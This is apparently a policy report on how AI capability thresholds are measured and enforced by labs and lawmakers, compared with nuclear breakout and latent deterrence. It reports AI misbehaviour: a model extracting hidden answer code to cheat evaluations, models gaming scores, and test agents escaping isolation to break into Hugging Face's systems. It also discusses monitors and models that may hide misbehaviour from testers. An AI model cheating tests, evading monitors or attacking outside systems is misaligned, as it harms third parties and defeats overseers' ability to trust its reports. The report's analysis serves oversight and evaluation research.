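A developer can also overstate a danger out of caution, by declaring that its model has reached a capability level when it only cannot rule this out. Suppose the developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance its model is above a capability threshold. The test is fairly easy, so 95% of models above the threshold pass it, but so do 30% of those below. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 44%, and the developer has to say it cannot rule out a capability the model probably lacks.

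A failed test is less reassuring when elicitation is poor. If only 60% of the models above the threshold pass, a model that fails still has a 12.5% chance of being above it. A developer with weak tests may therefore have to warn that it "cannot rule out" dangerous capability in a model that a developer with better tests could clear.

Such warnings can still be right, as OpenAI's warning about Astra was.

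### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected more cheating than it had in any public model tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts. The last column of the table below converts each gap into time, assuming that horizons double every four months.

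| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lead over the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | none |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given | over 18 months |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is accurate in that the model did not do the task, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have done the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as a success credits the model with long software projects it never completed, though in hacking, finding a way around the rules is part of the skill. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

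METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. From these it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion was reasonable, but METR reached it through expert judgement after the measurement had failed.

Later evidence favours the lower readings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that METR's November update found GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, a 270-hour horizon for the weaker Sol was far too high.

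The problem will be worse for some models than for others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. A low rate is not necessarily good news. Sol's cheating was fairly open, but METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

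Even if a model is honest, a test can be too easy to measure its capability. METR's chart lists Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" because the task set had too few harder tasks to fix an upper limit, and METR treats any figure above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress if the figure doubles about every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact.

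Adding harder tasks, as METR has done, helps for a while. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than anyone can replace them, because models reach near-maximum scores, are trained on the answers or become too closely fitted to the tests.

### A jump that a trend line would have missed

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. On 3 September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The score had doubled about seven times, on average in less than four weeks each time. If it had doubled every four months, as METR's time horizons have, it would have reached only about 1.4% in six months.

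This is partly because of how the games are scored. ARC Prize found an almost binary pattern, with leading models playing about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules. It had expected that models might solve a game but need many more moves than a person. A model that is gradually getting better at working out rules may therefore score almost nothing until it suddenly scores well.

Another part of the jump came from the harness. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, an eightfold increase. With OpenAI's memory features, they rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, less than threefold, although those two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The standard harness greatly understated Sol's ability, which made the improvement look more sudden than it was. Better elicitation of each model would therefore have improved the forecast of the next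 one, but probably not enough to predict 62.7%.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". The ability to solve puzzle games may not develop in the same way as the ability to make a weapon, but the Astra models' abrupt success on AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that performance on hacking tests can also jump.

### Bias and lag

Testers can make two errors that are easy to confuse. *Bias* is how far an estimate falls below a model's true level of danger at a given moment, and *lag* is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the tests detecting it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model that separates the two.

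They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that testers can order their tests along it. A test never reports a danger that the AI system lacks, but may miss one that it has. The estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is Y, and r(u) measures how well the tests cover level u, then the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y.

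The estimate stays at or below a level x only if every test between x and the true level misses. When coverage is a constant k, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d levels is exp(−k·d). The average shortfall settles at 1/k, so doubling the coverage halves this bias.

The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and the true level rises by one each period. The reported results use k = 2 for strong tests and k = 0.5 for weak ones. In a second run, coverage drops to 0.1 above level 6, as if testers lacked the resources to build harder tests.

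| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage: average lag | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Even coverage: chance of never detecting the crossing | almost none | just under 10% |
| Few tests above level 6: average lag | just under 0.5 periods | 1.27 periods |
| Few tests above level 6: chance of never detecting the crossing | about 10% | 40% |

The average lag includes only the runs in which the tests detected the crossing, which is why it falls for weak tests in the second run even though they miss the crossing far more often. A regulator who looked only at past lags would think the testing had improved.

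Suppose one level on this scale were one doubling of the time horizon. Weak tests would then underestimate the horizon by two doublings on average, so a model with a true horizon of eight hours would typically be measured at about two hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, the regulator would be eight months behind.

The reliability of these measurements also depends on which levels of danger testers focus on. Testers who concentrate on dangers near the level of current models have no tests ready when a more dangerous model arrives, while those who test only around a distant threshold get little warning that models are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between the two. They also show that starting late requires more resources, because testers must build the same coverage in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

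They also simulate competition between developers, assuming that pressure to release first reduces spending on new tests as capabilities grow. This is plausible, but the simulation does not test it. Early spending keeps the estimates accurate for a time, and their bias even shrinks. Then capabilities grow beyond what the tests can measure, a large bias appears just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing falls sharply. This pattern is dangerous because a period of good measurement gives people confidence in the tests just before they fail.

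These numbers should not be used in policy. Bova and colleagues chose them for illustration, and say they could not work out the coverage of real evaluations from published results. Their model also assumes that tests give no false positives, though they acknowledge that real tests do. It therefore does not account for scores inflated by cheating, or for precautionary warnings about AI systems that turn out to be harmless.

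Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's results to simulate models from 2025 to 2030, with horizons doubling about every seven months and testing costs doubling with task length. When money ran short, the simulated testers dropped the hardest tasks first. He compared two ways of detecting when models reached a horizon of 2^20 seconds, about twelve days. A difficulty-weighted percentage score detected this late or never unless the testers had almost their full budget. METR's curve-fitting method showed no such lag.

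That is a good argument for measuring task difficulty instead of counting correct answers, but the comparison makes METR's method look better than it would in practice, because Bova's simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the method fits. With Sol, METR did lose its most informative long tasks, and the curve it fitted to the rest had an upper limit of 11,400 hours. Even if the method's estimates don't lag on average, the estimate for a particular model can be too imprecise to be of much use to a regulator.

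### Incentives to misreport

Crossing a threshold can cost a developer money, because it may have to add safeguards, turn customers away or stop a training run. A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by testing with a small budget or basic tools, or by stopping testing once the result is convenient. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that results can change with choices as minor as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Staff may also fool themselves. Bova and colleagues describe how people facing a deadline can dismiss a warning as a false alarm, then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

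Outsiders are badly placed to catch this. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

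Customers and investors reward high scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI promoted Astra with the 99.9% result on ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize published 62.7% beside it on the same day. A warning that a model may be critically good at hacking can also work as advertising, and a government might want rivals to believe that its companies are further ahead than they are.

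These incentives probably do not cancel out, because they act on different tests. When Sol did badly on a benchmark that customers watch, OpenAI's staff investigated, blamed the harness and published a threefold gain. No company has the same commercial reason to discover that a biology test has understated its model's ability. A developer could exaggerate general ability and understate dangerous ability without making a false statement about either. A regulator could look for this by comparing the harness and budget behind a company's advertised scores with those behind its tests of dangerous ability.

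The record so far does not suggest wholesale concealment. OpenAI itself declared Astra critical, and METR's study inside Anthropic found an acceleration close to the one Anthropic had published. But these are only two cases, and both companies chose to let outsiders see the evidence.

### What an inspector gets from weighing uranium

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI evaluators. They weigh the cylinders at an enrichment plant, measure how enriched the uranium is, and compare the results with the operator's records. The stock at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the stock at the end. If it does not, the inspectors can calculate the difference in kilograms and ask the operator to explain it.

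Under the limits of the 2015 Iran deal, a 1% error in weighing the permitted uranium stock would have changed the estimated breakout time by less than a day. By contrast, METR's choice of how to count cheating moved its estimate for Sol by the equivalent of eighteen months or more.

Uranium accounting also has a serious gap, because it covers only material that inspectors know about and would miss a hidden plant. But the amount of uranium-235 in a cylinder does not depend on the inspector's skill, and nobody can increase it afterwards by writing better software. AI's closest counterpart is the computing power used in training, which an auditor could at least count. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developers have set safety buffers in months or in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better training methods. That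 adjustment has to be estimated, and even a perfect count would measure an input to the model, not its capabilities.

### A range or a precise trigger?

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that a capability threshold must be reasonably convenient to measure, that someone must be able to justify why crossing it raises the risk, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. Experts find it hardest to agree near the limit of a test, where a decision is most urgent. For example, METR could not choose among its own three numbers for Sol.

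A rule can still be precise about an event, such as a model taking over a particular simulated network, because two laboratories can check whether it happened. A required success rate is less exact, because a small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on AISI's first corporate range are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so they could not settle whether it had passed a 50% mark. A rule triggered by any success in ten attempts would catch a model with a true rate of 20% about nine times in ten, and a model with a rate of 5% four times in ten. A regulator who most wants to avoid missing a dangerous model might accept catching the weaker model that often.

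The remaining distance to a threshold is much harder to measure precisely. METR's intervals for leading models span three or more doublings, which is a year or more of progress. Such estimates can show which way a developer is moving and whether it is several years from a threshold or could reach it within a year, but they cannot distinguish three months from nine. A rule modelled on the Iran deal, which would keep every developer a fixed number of months from a capability, therefore demands more precision than current tests can provide. Current tests can support a rule that requires cheap precautions as soon as the pessimistic end of the range reaches the threshold, and expensive ones once a model succeeds at a specified test.

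## How do laws and company policies use the measurements?

Most rules still apply at release. A company tests a finished model, decides whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and adds safeguards before customers can use it. These rules do not cover models the company does not release. Other rules apply earlier, when staff begin using a model internally, during training, or when tests suggest that the model is approaching a threshold.

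### What OpenAI and Google promise

Company safety frameworks grew out of what Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, calls an if-then commitment. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards ready or stop advancing the model. Painter, METR's policy director, likes this because people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the rule. A sceptic expects the condition never to be met, so the promise should be easy to accept. Painter has also seen such promises lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could one day delay a product.

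OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon.

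Before releasing a model rated High in biology or hacking, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse. If the model is rated High in hacking, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to reach one of these levels, without waiting for a formal finding.

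OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that might evade basic oversight. The framework also sets alert thresholds, its version of the safety buffer. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level, the plan may consist of moving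 the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets Google change a threshold after a model has reached it.

For weapons and hacking, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, though it must protect the model's weights from theft earlier. For automated AI research and evasion of oversight, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal deployment. Google could therefore use a model with a critical level of hacking ability internally without the safeguards required for release, unless the model had also reached a critical level in automated AI research or evasion of oversight.

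### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

Anthropic used to make the strictest promise. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If it could not put the safeguards in place at once, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds:

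- helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, for now judged by AI research alone

For each of the four thresholds, Anthropic lists its own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. None of the thresholds is specifically about hacking.

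Anthropic made the change because it believes the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic now promises to delay only "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. If it has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

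Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but rivals and regulators cannot count on a pause left to the company's judgement. Anthropic is right that stopping while rivals continue might achieve little. OpenAI's exception deals with the same problem more narrowly, because it requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is responding to.

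Anthropic has replaced its old pledge mostly with promises to explain itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also publishes safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments. The table compares what the three companies require at each stage.

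| Trigger | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Safeguards against misuse at High in biology or hacking | Safeguards and a review at any critical or tracked level | Existing weapons safeguards, and a published analysis if a model is significantly more capable |
| Internal deployment | Safeguards against the model's own actions at High in hacking, for large-scale use | Safeguards for high-risk uses, at the research and oversight levels | A published analysis within 30 days if risks are significantly greater |
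| Training | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Protection of the weights at critical levels | Delay for highly capable models, in two competitive situations |
| Closeness to a threshold | Work on safeguards begins when a model looks likely to cross | An alert leads to an assessment and a response plan | The promise to delay when in the lead also covers a model it will imminently develop |

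Anthropic has tried and abandoned a numerical measure of a model's distance from a threshold. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective (method-adjusted) computing power away from a threshold. Anthropic tested after each fourfold increase, so the buffer left a 1.5-fold margin. In October 2024, the company dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

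Anthropic later found a better way to deal with uncertainty. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, a modest precaution it could take without knowing how close the model was to the threshold.

### What the laws reach

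The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they largely don't cover models that a company keeps internal.

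The EU's Code of Practice spells out the Act's requirements in more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. A signatory defines tiers of risk and estimates when it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. The signatory also agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The forecast is the closest any of these legal regimes comes to using breakout time, but it does not itself stop anyone from training. A company mainly has to explain the forecast and use it to plan.

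California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that sets their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and covers internal use of their models. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

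New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, so one model may become subject to several reporting systems.

| Trigger | EU Act and Code | California and, from 2027, New York |
|---|---|---|
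| Release | A report to the EU's AI Office under the Code | A public report |
| Internal deployment | Largely outside the Act if the model never reaches the EU market | The safety framework must cover it |
| Training | Notification at 10^25 operations | Coverage begins at 10^26 operations |
| Closeness to a threshold | Forecasts of the next risk tier under the Code | None set by the state; developers write their own thresholds |

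California leaves each company to decide what level of ability is too dangerous, but requires it to publish its own rule, follow it and explain any material change. A company could therefore lawfully weaken a pledge, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

Companies can also separate their legal promises from their more ambitious ones. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider practices, including some that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. If the state can enforce only the compliance documents, a promise to halt that appears only in a company's broader framework may have no legal force.

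California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers harm when a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's computers without clearly meeting any of these conditions.

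### From "cannot rule out" to release: GPT-6 Astra

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking under the company's own rules. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning whenever Astra could act through tools, and to interrupt risky activity.

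OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work until it could meet the new requirements. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

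On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it built one attack on a well-protected browser, which let a web page run commands on the user's computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

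OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions, with wider access to follow for people doing defensive security work. It warned other customers that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones with no obvious connection to security.

Read literally, OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work but continued other work under tighter controls, and it restarted its largest run four days before the designation. It then judged its safeguards sufficient. That judgement may well have been sound, but OpenAI's announcement did not set out a general Critical standard that outsiders could check it against. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level,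 but it was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It is unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the break-in at Hugging Face. The finding that Astra might be Critical led more directly to the strictest security requirements and the decision to monitor every use of Astra with tools.

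### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in is the best evidence that a model can do harm before release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym got into Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

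No customer had asked for the attack, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it was not using them everywhere inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is critical, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

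The incident provides weaker support for capability thresholds in particular. OpenAI later rebuilt part of the test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A rule based on hacking ability alone would have treated Astra as the greater danger. The result is a good reason to measure a model's behaviour as well as its skill, although it comes from OpenAI's own simulation, and a model that recognised the test might have behaved better in it. Isolation and monitoring would have reduced the danger from either model, however close it was to a threshold.

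### Objections to capability thresholds

**The levels are vague.** The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level for hacking requires a model to automate attacks, though AI might make human hackers far more effective before it can do that. Words such as "hardened", meaning well protected, are also open to interpretation. OpenAI counted Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system as evidence that it could defeat many hardened systems. But Irregular recorded no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, as noted in the discussion of cyber ranges.

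Automated AI research is even harder to define. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. For example, if computing power and better methods each normally provide a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together, doubling the speed would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is not directly comparable, because it concerned well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities overall. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

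Specifying the tests in advance would make the rule clearer, but the tests would soon be out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying them in its policy in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. It would be better for the policy to define the harmful outcome and for the company to publish the test, the setup and the pass mark before each assessment. The company could then improve its tests from one model to the next, but could not choose a pass mark after seeing the result.

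**Companies assess themselves.** At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking capability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, cites an allegation that OpenAI released the model without certain safeguards that its own framework required. The group argues that ambiguous wording can let a company put release ahead of its own safety rules, and it wants independent checks before release.

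Self-assessment has not always favoured release, as OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra because of its own findings. But nothing in the process would have forced a less cautious company to do the same. Developers will probably always do much of the testing because they usually know their models best, but it is harder to leave them the final decision on an expensive release.

A developer that treats every doubtful result as a crossing will apply the rule's requirements to many models that lack the capability. In the worked example of a test that some harmless models pass, a model that passed had only a 44% chance of being dangerous, so more than half the models that triggered the rule would be harmless.

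Whether that is too many depends on the cost of the precaution. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the harm it would avert multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. At a 44% chance, the harm averted must be more than about 2.3 times the cost. A model that fails the test has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so the harm averted must be more than 50 times the cost. Extra monitoring can meet that higher threshold if the possible harm is large enough, while halting a whole company's training may not.

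Painter's claim that sceptics lose nothing therefore holds only if tests can show that a model lacks the capability, and he warned in 2025 that this was getting harder. The burden also depends on the size of the company. Painter describes developers at the leading edge with fewer than 30 employees, and one such developer told him that meeting the security requirements might take the whole team. Cheaper security tools would help these companies more than a lower threshold would.

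### Computing power and company size as triggers

Measuring computing power avoids some of these problems. A company can work out before a training run how much it will use, and an auditor can check the records afterwards. The model cannot lower the figure by underperforming, and the measurement doesn't require an agreed definition of "hardened".

However, the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training as before. Better methods also make a fixed threshold less useful each year. If they triple efficiency annually, as in Anthropic's illustration, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and would fall below the EU's threshold soon afterwards. Distillation can bring a capable model under the threshold sooner. Regulators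 could lower the threshold over time, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models.

Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork they may not be able to afford. But a 30-person start-up or a government-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model without earning $500 million a year. California deals with part of this problem by requiring smaller developers above its computing threshold to report on new models and serious incidents. It exempts them from the duties on safety frameworks and internal-use summaries, so a small company that keeps a dangerous model in-house has fewer duties than a large company with a harmless one.

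Thresholds for computing power and revenue are best used to decide which developers must test their models. The test results can then determine the safeguards, with isolation and monitoring required for any model that can act through tools. A regulator would also need the power to apply these rules to a developer below both thresholds when there is evidence that its model is dangerous, since a distilled model may be small, cheap and very good at hacking.

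## Did the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly deter attacks or attract them?

The rules described so far treat a near-threshold model as a problem for its developer and for regulators at home, but foreign governments may also react to it. The best-documented record of such reactions concerns nuclear weapons. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counted 31 countries that built plants to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of the others ran their plants undisturbed, but foreign aircraft bombed the nuclear sites of a few.

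### Threatening an enemy with a bomb that does not exist

A state with nuclear weapons can strike back with them on the day of an attack, whereas a latent state has to build one first. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Matthew Fuhrmann describes three threats that a latent state can still make.

The mildest threat is to acquire the bomb, which he calls *deterrence by proliferation*. Egypt's president Nasser used it in 1961, when he declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In *deterrence by delayed attack*, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Iraq began a crash programme for this purpose after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. *Deterrence by doubt* relies on an enemy's fear that a bomb may already exist. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general who led the coalition against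 Iraq, had this fear before his ground offensive. He attacked anyway, and the coalition freed Kuwait in four days, well before Iraq's target date.

The delay weakens all of these threats, though it weakens deterrence by doubt the least. An attacker may not think that far ahead. If it does, it can use the time to stop the bomb from being built, through sanctions, air strikes or a quick conquest. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any state without nuclear weapons today could assemble one in the days it would have in such a war. Consequences that arrive years later also matter less to a leader who may be out of office by then.

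Building the bomb can also hurt the latent state. It may face sanctions and lose allies, and it can carry out its threat to build only once, since states that arm rarely disarm. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled bombs it built itself. A rival may reasonably doubt that a state would build the bomb over a minor quarrel. Worse, the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, or lead the rival to build its own bomb first.

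Fuhrmann sets out his argument in words, but for deterrence by proliferation it comes down to a short inequality. Let B be what an attacker gains from attacking, after subtracting the ordinary costs of fighting, and let C be the cost of living with a nuclear-armed enemy. The fraction d is how much of that cost still counts after the delay. The target will arm with probability a if the attacker strikes and with probability n if it holds back. Attacking is then worth B − a × d × C, and holding back is worth −n × d × C, so the attack pays when

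B > (a − n) × d × C

Suppose C is 100, d is 0.8, and the target has a 60% chance of arming if attacked and a 10% chance otherwise. The attack must then gain more than 40 to be worthwhile. If the attacker thinks the target has a 50% chance of arming even if left alone, any gain above 8 is enough. And if bombing would cut the chance of arming from 50% to 20%, the right-hand side becomes −24, so the attacker would strike even at a net loss, provided it was less than 24. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much deterrence depends on the promise, implicit in Kukoč's warning, not to arm if left alone, and how the same programme gives others a reason to attack once they stop believing that promise.

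### Fuhrmann's conditions for success

Many scholars have concluded that latent deterrence does not work. Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace but that the mere ability to build them would invite instability. Fuhrmann thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that latent deterrence can succeed when a state can make fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), has reassured others that it is not arming, and has a great deal at stake.

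A state that can make fissile material can build a bomb sooner. Of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, seven succeeded, taking an average of ten years to get a demonstration plant running and fifteen to build a large one. A state that already has a plant may therefore be a decade or two ahead of one that does not. A working programme also attracts other governments' attention. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active enrichment programme, and foreign governments worried about Argentina rather than Belgium.

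Fuhrmann also expects such a programme to be harder to destroy. A country with working fuel plants usually has many sites, and attackers cannot be sure they know of them all. Brazil, for instance, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle sites and six reactors across four states.

High stakes make it believable that a state would build nuclear weapons despite the drawbacks. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response. But a crushing military defeat might lead a state to build one. During the Falklands War of 1982, staff of the US National Security Council warned that humiliating Argentina would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapon. Argentina's latent capability worried these officials, but it didn't prevent a British victory, and Argentina never built a weapon.

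The inequality shows reassurance more clearly than any other part of the theory. A state can reassure its rivals by accepting inspections, complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and avoiding work that only a bomb-maker needs, such as preparing a test site. Fuhrmann calls this a restrained programme, as opposed to one whose leaders have firmly decided to build weapons. But a state that convinces everyone it has no bomb can no longer use their doubt to deter them. Restraint also does nothing to stop a rival from arming against someone else. South Korean promises were largely irrelevant when North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, because North Korea feared the United States.

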